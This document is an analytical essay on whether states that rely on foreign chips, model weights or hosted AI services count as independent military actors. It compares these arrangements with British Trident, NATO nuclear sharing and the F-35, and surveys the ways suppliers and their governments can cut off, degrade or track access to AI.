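# Sovereign AI Programs and Supplier-Controlled Access: Do Dependent States Count as Independent Military Actors?

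## Frontier AI, the states that produce it and the states that buy it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers in the United States and China train nearly all of them. Other governments that want AI of this quality buy chips, rent cloud services or obtain models from abroad, often on terms that the seller or the seller's government can change later. Anyone who forecasts wars between states armed with AI therefore has to decide whether a state running frontier AI that another state can switch off counts as a separate actor, able to start or win a war with AI, or as an extension of its supplier.

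Militaries already use such models. Adam Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Claude, a model from the US developer Anthropic, supported US military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Foreign customers have more reason to worry about such disputes than the developer's own government does.

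Forecasts of conflict depend on how many actors can act alone, because n actors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could fight. Two actors form one pair, and ten form 45. If every pair had a 1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one war that year would be 1 percent with two actors and about 36 percent with ten (1 − 0.99⁴⁵). Real pairs differ a great deal. Many have no quarrel, and a state that rents its AI from an American firm might use it against a neighbor but probably not against the United States. Still, a forecaster who counts eight buyers as separate actors alongside the United States and China starts with 45 pairs, while one who counts the buyers as part of their suppliers starts with one.

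### The supply chain

Chip design is the first step. AI chips, also called accelerators, carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the US firm Nvidia supplied 62.5 percent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and that Google supplied 25.4 percent, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. China's Huawei also designs AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

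TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2025, roughly 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips came from Taiwan, 6 percent from South Korea, 3 percent from the United States and 1 percent from China, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by the business-data vendor WireScreen. A vendor's briefing is weak evidence for the exact shares, but the ranking agrees with Stanford's account. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest circuits onto silicon. Export restrictions keep advanced lithography machines out of China. In May 2026 Huawei announced a possible way around these restrictions, a design approach that could by 2031 give its chips the transistor density that TSMC aims to reach in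 2028, according to a Lowy Institute report quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*.

A finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The most important memory suppliers to American chip designers are the South Korean firms SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, and Samsung, which works with Nvidia's rival AMD. Memory, silicon wafers for the processors, and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor are the principal bottlenecks in chip production, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. Epoch AI expects the Chinese firm Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

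The chips go into data centers, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. The largest sites show a similar gap. Huawei's center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks as the largest in the world. Power is the one step where some buyers have an advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain American construction, while Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers. Chatham House, the London think tank, suggests that energy may give such states more leverage than any other ingredient of AI.

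Developers use this compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) to produce weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of frontier models in an Epoch AI database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database covers selected models and does not measure a country's whole AI effort, but its selection is relevant to the question of who can train a frontier model.

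Most users of a trained model never hold its weights. They send requests over a network to a data center where the provider runs the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a model can start under national control and then acquire foreign dependencies through updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services. Skilled staff are also scarce and mobile. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014, and according to Chatham House, the sale started a steady movement of British AI specialists to the United States.

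Producer states host frontier AI developers, while dependent states rely on chips, services or models from abroad for their advanced AI. In practice only the United States and China are producer states, and neither is self-sufficient. The United States relies on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

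### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's most recent estimate combines customs records with domestic production figures. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other states have the remaining 18 percent or so. The American share is growing. About 78 percent of the capacity added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, according to Epoch figures relayed by ABP Live, an Indian news outlet that puts India's share of global compute at 1.6 percent.

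Many summaries still give China 15 percent and the United States about 75 percent, but those are shares of the performance of the GPU clusters, large groups of linked chips, that Epoch AI had recorded by May 2025. The newer estimate covers chips generally, so the drop from 15 to 10 percent need not mean that China lost that much ground. Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, a paper specification that is a poor guide to how well the chips work together.

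Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If India's 1.6 percent applied to that total, it would have around 270,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.74 million for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. The dates and methods do not match exactly, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than six to one.

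National shares of AI compute show where chips are located, not who owns or uses them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they run on. The Chinese company ByteDance gained access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Malaysia was the host state, meaning the data center was on its territory, but a Chinese company used the chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Lennart Heim, an analyst of AI export controls, said that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely from anywhere. A table of compute by country is therefore a poor guide to which governments could use it to fight,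 because it overstates the capacity of host states and omits what states rent abroad.

### Chips, weights and hosted access

A dependent state can obtain three things from abroad. They leave it in very different positions at a cut-off, when a supplier ends access, deliveries or support.

Advanced chips often require an export license, which is a government's permission to give a foreign recipient a controlled item or access to it. Once the chips are installed in a data center that the buyer owns and staffs, a refusal to sell more does not by itself stop them from working, and AI hardware generally lasts several years. But a fixed stock falls behind quickly, because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The buyer also needs a model to run on the chips.

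Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without asking permission, and the developer has no ordinary means of taking the copy back. Models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run are called open-weight models. Chatham House judges that relying on foreign open-weight models is significantly better for a smaller state than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but still calls it a form of dependence. The state remains dependent because its copy does not improve unless it can train the model further, and it gets the next version only if the developer chooses to release one. A government that runs downloaded weights on a foreign company's cloud also gives up most of the benefit of having them.

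With hosted access, the state has only an account. The provider keeps the weights and the machines, receives every request, and can turn the service off within minutes. The cut-off of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a loss of hosted access. Hosted access is the easiest of the three to get because it requires no data center. It also generally offers the newest models, whose weights many developers do not release.

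Supplier control is the power of a foreign firm or its government to refuse, monitor, limit or end a state's use of what it supplied. It is strongest over hosted access and weakest over weights that the state already holds on its own chips. A firm may use this power for reasons unrelated to war. Segal notes that large AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. Many arrangements mix the categories. A state may have an enormous data center on its soil, full of the best chips, and still reach the model only through a service that a foreign developer runs there.

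### What governments mean by sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to bring some or all of the chips, data centers, data and models it uses under national control. Chatham House defines it more loosely, as a state's capacity to shape, build and use AI according to its own interests, and reports that dozens of countries have published strategies for it. Governments and analysts use the term for at least three different aims.

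One standard for AI sovereignty is control of every layer, from chip factories to finished models. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, concludes that this is "structurally infeasible for almost any country," and Chatham House reaches the same conclusion about the United States and China. This standard is far too strict as a test of military independence. The United States would fail it because Taiwanese factories make its chips, even though a halt in Taiwanese production would not immediately shut down any American data center. No country would count as an independent AI power.

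Tanner and colleagues instead recommend managed interdependence, in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, spreads its purchases over several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. This is sensible advice for a ministry worried about prices or an outage, but it protects less against a political refusal to supply, because the suppliers may answer to the same government. A state that splits its orders between Nvidia and Google, for example, still depends on a single export-control authority.

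Singh and Sengupta turn a similar idea into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and national norms (N), and define its sovereignty as a weighted sum, S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, with weights that add up to 1. They built the index to help governments divide a budget, and a sum is reasonable for that purpose because moving money between pillars changes the total. The index misleads when applied to war, where the weakest necessary part sets the limit and an average hides it. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on data, compute and norms but 0.1 on models gets 0.7, even though a supplier could cut off its only capable model. Singh and Sengupta let strong data and compute together raise the model score, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

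The remaining meaning is that data stays in the country. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localization, a legal duty to store data inside the country, from data sovereignty, full control over the data and the technology that stores and processes it. Under localization, a foreign company can still manage the servers. Localization can make foreign surveillance harder, which matters to armed forces, but it does not keep a model running after the provider withdraws it.

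Of these definitions, the one Tanner and colleagues begin with, a country's capacity to make independent decisions about its AI, best fits military questions, provided it is applied to decisions the supplier opposes. What the state can still do on the day the supplier objects, and in the months after, matters more than where the chips came from. This gives four tests: whether the state can use the system without the supplier's permission (consent), whether it can do so while the supplier tries to stop it (opposition), whether the system stays useful for long enough after a cut-off (endurance), and whether the state can replace and improve it alone (renewal).

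## What makes a supplied weapon or system independent

The four tests need tighter wording before they can sort real cases. Under the consent test, any action the supplier must take before each use, such as issuing a code, counts as a permission. The opposition test covers only what a supplier can do as a supplier, such as withholding a code or closing a network the system depends on. It excludes armed attack, because few states could keep any weapon working against an American attack. A state can pass one of these two tests and fail the other. A customer of an online service may use it all day without asking anyone but lose it as soon as the provider objects. A garrison that needs a foreign officer's key to fire a missile has no right to act alone, but it might be able to take the key.

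A state passes the endurance test if the system stays useful after a cut-off for at least as long as the conflict in which the state needs it, so the same system can be enough for a war of days but not for a war of years. The state passes the renewal test if it can build and improve a substitute on its own. If building the substitute takes longer than the supplied system stays useful, the state still has no useful system until the substitute is ready.

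A minister told the House of Lords in July 2025 that the government had complete control over the operational use of all British weapons systems, including the nuclear deterrent. Lord Empey objected that weapons need maintenance and renewal, some of it outside Britain, and asked "how independent is 'independent'?" The minister replied that the word "means what it says," according to the record on Westminster Brief. The minister's answer addressed whether Britain needs another state's consent to use its weapons, but Empey had asked whether Britain could sustain and renew them on its own.

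The House of Commons Defence Committee had drawn a similar distinction in 2006 between independence of operation, which it said Britain had chosen, and independence of acquisition, which it said France had chosen at a significantly higher cost. The UK government's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) reprints that finding and replies to it. Independence of operation corresponds to consent and opposition, and independence of acquisition corresponds to renewal. Endurance falls between the two and is the hardest to judge for Britain.

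### Britain and France

Britain always keeps one of its four Vanguard-class submarines at sea, armed with Trident II D5 missiles made by the American company Lockheed Martin. Only the Prime Minister can authorize their use, according to the UK government's guide *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* (August 2026). According to the government's 2006 reply, the order to fire is sent using British codes and equipment, the submarines can operate without the American GPS satellites, and the missile steers by inertial guidance, which tracks its own motion without an outside signal. This matters for the opposition test because a missile that needed GPS would give Washington a way to interfere. The government has an obvious interest in calling its deterrent independent, and its 2006 reply dismissed contrary evidence that the committee had heard. But Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US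 support* (2025), which urges Britain to explore substitutes for American help, agrees that the Prime Minister can launch without outside input.

The Trident missiles on British submarines have to go back to the United States every few years for maintenance. *The United Kingdom*, an older page from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that Britain leases them from a pool of 58 shared with the US Navy, while Chatham House describes them as purchased. Legal title matters less here than location, because Britain has physical possession of the missiles on its patrolling submarines, while the United States has those at the depot in Kings Bay, Georgia.

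Estimates of how long Britain's Trident force would last after an American cut-off vary. The Trident Commission, an inquiry led by the British think tank BASIC, reported in 2014 that the deterrent fundamentally depends on American acquiescence. BASIC's *Trident report* relays the *Guardian* journalist Richard Norton-Taylor's reading that it would last "months at best" without American help. A quotation in RUSI's *UK urged to prepare for Donald Trump halting Trident partnership* (2025) is less pessimistic: Britain would have "a load of Trident missiles" in reserve and could eventually replace them, but at an "excruciating" cost. The two views are compatible if the months refer to how long Britain could keep up normal patrols with fully serviced missiles, and the reserve to missiles that would probably still fly. On either view, the force would last much longer than a nuclear war, which could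 end within days.

Britain fails the renewal test because it does not make ballistic missiles. It designs and builds its own submarines, and it builds its own warheads, which the government calls sovereign although NTI's *United Kingdom Nuclear Overview* traces their design to the American W76. In 2006 the Defence Committee assumed that procuring a replacement for Trident would take about 14 years, and the government called it imprudent to assume that even new submarines could be ready that fast. The submarines are now due in the early 2030s. A missile program that started from nothing would hardly be quicker, so the gap between T and R is probably a decade or more. French missiles might be a faster substitute if they could work in British submarines, but then Britain would depend on France. The US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement, which the two governments extended indefinitely in 2024, contains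 clauses that make it hard to terminate, though Chatham House warns that Washington could ignore it or threaten to. The agreement makes a cut-off less likely but does not change T or R.

France passes all four tests, at least by its own account. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, an information brochure from 2026, describes French warheads, missiles, submarines, aircraft and command links, and the president's sole authority over their use. The warheads need tritium, a radioactive gas that must be renewed because half of any stock decays every 12 years. After t years without new supplies, a state would have a fraction 2^(−t/12) left, or about 75 percent after five years. France therefore runs a national tritium program, which President Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, credits with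 letting the country keep producing weapons in total independence. France has dismantled its uranium and plutonium production plants, so it recycles its existing stock of both. That stock limits the increase in warheads that Macron ordered in the same speech, but no foreign government sets the limit.

### Bombs on the soil of other states

Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands host American B61 nuclear bombs and keep aircraft and pilots ready to drop them. NATO describes US control and custody of these weapons as "absolute." The arrangement dates from the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed NATO stockpiles that would stay under American control and custody (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). In wartime the US president can authorize the release of weapons to allied governments under the Atomic Energy Act (Minsk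 Dialogue, 2023), and allied pilots could drop the bombs only after that authorization.

Host governments can refuse to let their pilots fly a nuclear strike, and according to a 2020 NATO factsheet, allies keep political control of all aspects of nuclear decision-making. But refusing to take part in a strike is much less power than being able to order one. A forecaster estimating how many states could start a nuclear war needs to count the states that can order a strike.

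Britain will soon have both kinds of weapon. It is buying at least 12 F-35A fighters for NATO's nuclear mission, and the government's 2026 guide says that in a crisis they could carry US nuclear weapons, "which would remain under US control." The guide calls this role separate from the independent deterrent. If Britain retired its Trident submarines and kept the fighters, it would have nuclear-capable aircraft, trained crews and perhaps American bombs on its soil, but there would be no reason to count it differently from Belgium.

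Macron announced in March 2026 that French nuclear-armed aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as possible hosts. Macron ruled out sharing the final decision on nuclear use, its planning or its execution. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands could therefore host both US and French nuclear forces and still have no nuclear weapon that they could use on their own.

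### The rule behind the usual count

Most lists count nine nuclear-armed states. The Wire, an Indian news site, describes Britain as the only one that leases its missiles and says the other eight designed and built both their warheads and their delivery systems. Counting only states that built both would therefore exclude Britain and leave eight. Counting every state with nuclear weapons on its territory would add Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to the nine, for a total of at least thirteen. *Nuclear weapons sharing 2023* (2023) also records Russia's claim to have put warheads in Belarus, which would be the fourteenth if the claim is true. Eight states form 28 pairs that could fight, nine form 36, and thirteen form 78.

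The usual count of independent nuclear powers fits a rule that a state is independent if it decides whether to release its weapons. Officials reason this way too. NATO says that Britain and France contribute to deterrence because they are "separate centres of decision-making," so an adversary has to reckon with London and Paris as well as Washington. Macron calls Britain an independent nuclear power, although Britain, unlike France, uses American missiles.

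Counting by physical custody would give the same nine nuclear powers, since American personnel guard the American bombs in Europe. The custody and release rules would give different answers if a host state's army overpowered the guards and seized the bombs. The host would then have custody, but coded locks, known as permissive action links, would still keep it from using the bombs, so the release rule would not yet count it as a nuclear power. If its engineers later managed to rework the bombs or use their material in the state's own weapons, it would be reasonable to count it from that date.

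The locks have not always existed. In the late 1950s the United States stationed Thor missiles in Britain under a dual-key system, in which a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Little prevented the British from seizing the American key, according to a copy of a Wikipedia article on doc.surf. That is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, Britain would have failed the consent test and probably passed the opposition test. Thor did not change the number of nuclear states because Britain already had its own bombs, which first entered service in 1956. If the same missiles had been in a state without its own nuclear weapons, that state would have counted as a nuclear power by practical ability but not by legal authority.

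Ukraine came closer to testing the release rule. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Soviet strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory while Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had sent the last of the warheads to Russia by 1996, and analysts still disagree about how quickly it could have gained control of them. Lists of nuclear-armed states generally leave Ukraine out, as the rule implies, but it would have belonged on them if it had bypassed the codes.

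The usual count therefore depends more on what a state can do than on what it has a legal right to do. A state counts if it can fire the weapon even when the supplier objects. Of the four tests, opposition matters most. Renewal does not matter, since Britain would fail that test and is still counted. Endurance rarely matters, because nuclear forces last for years and a nuclear war would probably be shorter than that.

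### What an F-35 buyer would lose

The F-35 is a better test of endurance, because air forces use it daily. About twenty countries have bought or helped to develop this American stealth fighter. In March 2025, after Washington abruptly stopped military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether the United States could switch the aircraft off. At least two American allies were publicly reconsidering their fighter plans, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

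No evidence has appeared that the F-35 has a kill switch, and officials with direct knowledge of the jet have rejected the claim. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* quotes the Pentagon office that runs the program as saying "There is no kill switch." The Swiss defense ministry said that nobody can block the jets remotely and that Switzerland needs no consent to use them in its own defense. The Belgian chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said "We have no indication that this is possible." The manufacturer and the buyers all have reasons to reassure the public. In The Defense Post, a spokesman for the German arms firm Hensoldt said the claim might be "more than just a rumor" but did not elaborate. He also said, more plausibly, that withholding software updates could ground the aircraft.

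TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that if American support stopped, spare parts would run short first. The program struggles to supply them even in peacetime, and shortages already ground many American F-35s. Buyers cannot repair many components themselves because they arrive sealed for export-control reasons and must go back to designated facilities. A buyer could keep some jets flying by stripping parts from others, but the fleet would shrink each time.

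The jets that still flew would be less likely to survive. Before each sortie, crews load mission data files that describe enemy air defenses, and the aircraft uses them to identify threats and plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. These files depend on work done in the United States under US policy, and most foreign customers cannot test them independently outside the country. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the files, and Washington refused in 2009, according to a post by the aviation writer Bill Sweetman that TWZ quotes. As an enemy moved or changed its radars, the files would become less accurate. TWZ gives no figure for T but concludes that the jets would become unusable "maybe not instantly, but soon enough."

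Replacing the F-35 would take much longer. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British defense institute RUSI, estimated that building a credible British force without it would take a decade and vast investment. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 after Turkey bought Russian S-400 air-defense missiles, and withheld aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for.

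So an ordinary F-35 buyer passes the consent test and, for the first sorties, the opposition test. It fails the renewal test and, in a long war, the endurance test. Even if the denials of a kill switch are all true, the buyer may be unable to sustain six months of fighting. Israel has done better than other customers by negotiating the right to operate outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do heavy maintenance at home, although it still gets spare parts from abroad. Those rights lengthen T, but they don't give Israel the ability to build the aircraft.

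Bronk also doubts that the jet is the main problem for most European air forces, arguing that dependence on F-35 data "isn't your main problem" if targeting, long-range communications, reconnaissance and munitions are all American. The same objection applies to any count of independent military actors, because a state can pass all four tests for one system and still be unable to use it in war if it fails them for the satellites or missiles that the system needs.

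### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI supply raises the same questions about a supplier's power as arms supply does. A developer could truthfully deny that its model has a kill switch and still control the updates, the security fixes and the machines the model runs on. As with Trident, a long-term contract makes a cut-off less likely but does not make the customer better able to survive one.

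Downloaded weights run on a state's own chips are the closest equivalent to Trident among the ways of getting AI from abroad. The table does not cover technical means a supplier might use to access a customer's chips.

| Arrangement | Consent | Opposition | Endurance | Renewal | Closest military case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the state's own chips | Pass | Pass | Depends on the opponent | Fail, unless the state can train models and replace chips | British Trident |
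| State's own chips, but a foreign developer's hosted model | Pass while the contract lasts | Fail for that model | None for that model; the chips remain | Fail | An F-35 that needed an American connection to take off |
| Account with a service in another country | Pass while the contract lasts | Fail | None | Fail | None of the cases above |

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker partly because states keep those weapons mainly to avoid having to fire them, so the decision to release them may never arise. Armed forces use AI every day to sort intelligence, plan operations and write software, so a supplier that objects to a war can withdraw at any point during it. The opposition test therefore applies throughout a conflict, and a state that passes it at the start may fail it later.

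AI also ages much faster than nuclear weapons. The Trident D5 entered British service in 1994, and its life extension runs to 2042. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip sales double every nine months, and at that rate quarterly sales would be sixteen times as large after three years. A state cut off at the start of that period would still have its old chips and model, which would translate intercepted messages as well as before, but it would fall behind other states. Macron says that France does not need an arsenal as large as its rivals', only the certainty of inflicting damage from which an attacker would not recover. Frontier AI has no known equivalent of that threshold. If an older model is enough to beat a neighbor that has none, T could be several years, but against a producer state it might be a few months. Renewal, which is not part of the nuclear count, may therefore matter a great deal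 in a count of AI powers.

Seizing a model would matter more than seizing a bomb because a model can be copied. A host state that took an American bomb would have one locked bomb, while a state that obtained a frontier model's weights in usable form could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The state could then use the model without the supplier's consent and despite its opposition, but it would still depend on the supplier for renewal.

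An AI system hosted on the supplier's territory has no close military parallel. Under NATO nuclear sharing, the supplier holds the codes, but the weapons are on the user's territory, where the user could seize them. A state that has only an account on a foreign AI service could not seize the system in this way.

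## How a supplier can stop or limit a state's use of AI

Supplier control over AI is one case of a wider pattern in the world economy, which the political scientists Farrell and Newman describe in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). International networks for money, goods and information have a few hubs with far more connections than the other points. A government with authority over a hub can make it report what passes through, and so learn a great deal about everyone who depends on the network. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. The government can also make the hub shut somebody out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

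A government with a hub on its territory has these powers only if it also has the laws and agencies to use them. The United States had both powers over financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange international transfers, as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, it could make American companies hand over information without needing its allies' agreement, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be excluded.

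Nvidia supplies most new AI computing power, and five American companies own most of what is already installed, so AI has hubs too. The US government has also found a legal way to close a hub. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The United States therefore has a chokepoint over hosted AI that it lacked over the internet in 2019, although using it in June 2026 also cut off Americans.

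Farrell and Newman were arguing against the more optimistic view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had suggested that global networks have several competing hubs and that the imbalances in them would shrink over time. But in AI compute, the American share is still growing. Dependence still runs in both directions to some extent. Maclaren, a former British officer, points out in the opinion article *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question* that Western armed forces are a growing market for American suppliers and that weakening its allies would harm Washington. These considerations make a cut-off less likely but do not prevent one.

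### The means of control

The table lists the main ways a supplier or its government can monitor, limit or deny a state's use of AI. The speeds are rough judgments that assume the state already has a working system.

| Means of control | Who holds it | What it can do | Speed | Status in December 2026 | Tests it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | Exporting government; chipmaker | Deny | Years, because installed chips keep running | In use | Renewal; endurance in a long war |
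| Ending software, driver and repair support | Chipmaker, or its government by order | Limit, later deny | Months to years | Congress is considering limits on servicing chipmaking tools | Endurance |
| Closing a hosted model | Developer, or its government by order | Watch, deny | Minutes to days | Used in June 2026 | Opposition, endurance |
| Restricting a cloud account | Cloud company, or its government by order | Watch, limit, deny | Minutes to days | US rule in force against Chinese firms | Opposition, endurance |
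| Limiting what a model will answer | Developer | Limit | Immediate | Routine | Opposition, for the blocked tasks |
| Checking where a chip is | Chipmaker; US officials during audits | Watch | Continuous | Nvidia has announced a requirement for some foreign firms | None directly |
| Locking a chip remotely | Whoever controls the lock | Deny | Immediate, or when a code expires | Only an idea; no current US bill is known to require it | Opposition; also consent if the chip needs regular codes |

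Withholding new chips is the slowest method, but a buyer can do little about it except smuggle them. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Chipmakers have some of this power themselves, because they decide whose orders to fill first. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) claims that geopolitics as well as commerce determined which countries got priority for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025.

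If a supplier stopped supporting its AI chips, the effects would be gradual. The installed driver, the program through which the rest of the computer uses the chip, would keep working, but the owner would lose security fixes, compatibility with newer software and a source of replacement parts. The closest thing to a precedent concerns chipmaking machines. A US bill called the Match Act would at first have barred firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. The version that congressional leaders have now approved would allow servicing with US permission, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML is Dutch, so the bill shows that American lawmakers are willing to regulate repairs by a foreign company.

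If a developer cuts off a hosted model, a state with a cloud account can still run any other model whose weights it holds, but it loses the machines it needs to do so if the cloud company closes the account. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese firms' remote use of AI chips in other countries, so the US government already treats chip rental as something it can forbid. Cloud companies can also let their home government see what customers do. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American companies to produce data they store anywhere in the world, and Gupta cites this as a reason why a data center on a state's own soil does not guarantee control over the data in it.

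### Limits short of a cut-off

A developer can keep serving a customer while withholding some of a model's capabilities. When British and American government evaluators tested leading models on cyberattacks in July 2026, they switched off the safeguards on the American closed models, because the safeguards make the models refuse some requests. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the results therefore do not describe those models as companies ordinarily serve them. A foreign army with an ordinary account would get the restricted version. Gupta cites reports that Anthropic's rules for classified American military use will differ from those for its standard products, which suggests that a developer's own government may get better terms.

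The restrictions could also change during a war. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch," in which a provider slows its responses, quietly lowers a model's accuracy or substitutes an older version. The provider's home government could use this to weaken a customer's armed forces while the provider denied doing anything. Gupta cites no case of an AI developer doing this. A state could detect some of these changes by sending the same test questions every day, but a drop in the scores would not show who had ordered the change.

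Something similar happened with a satellite service in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, the military service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. This made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because the restrictions followed President Trump's demand that Ukraine stop attacking Russian refineries. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield. Trump replied that "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon," according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026), which cites Euronews. Musk later said that SpaceX had throttled Starlink in Ukraine, while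 Kyiv reported that speeds had recovered. The officials' suspicion remains unproven, but Ukraine's forces lost part of a service during a war and could not make anyone restore it.

### Tracking chips and locking them

Location checks are further along in practice than the other proposed controls. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on the customer's servers reads operating data and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell and newer chips, the software also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). Customers can use the results to show American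 export-control officials where their chips are.

Nvidia's system judges location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the question must have come from within about 100 kilometers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell a data center in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but perhaps not from one in Singapore.

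Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's stock. The company also plans site inspections after delivery. It has not said when the new requirement will start and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would write chip tracking into American law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports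 this from an interview with MIT Technology Review and notes that Foster had nothing in writing.

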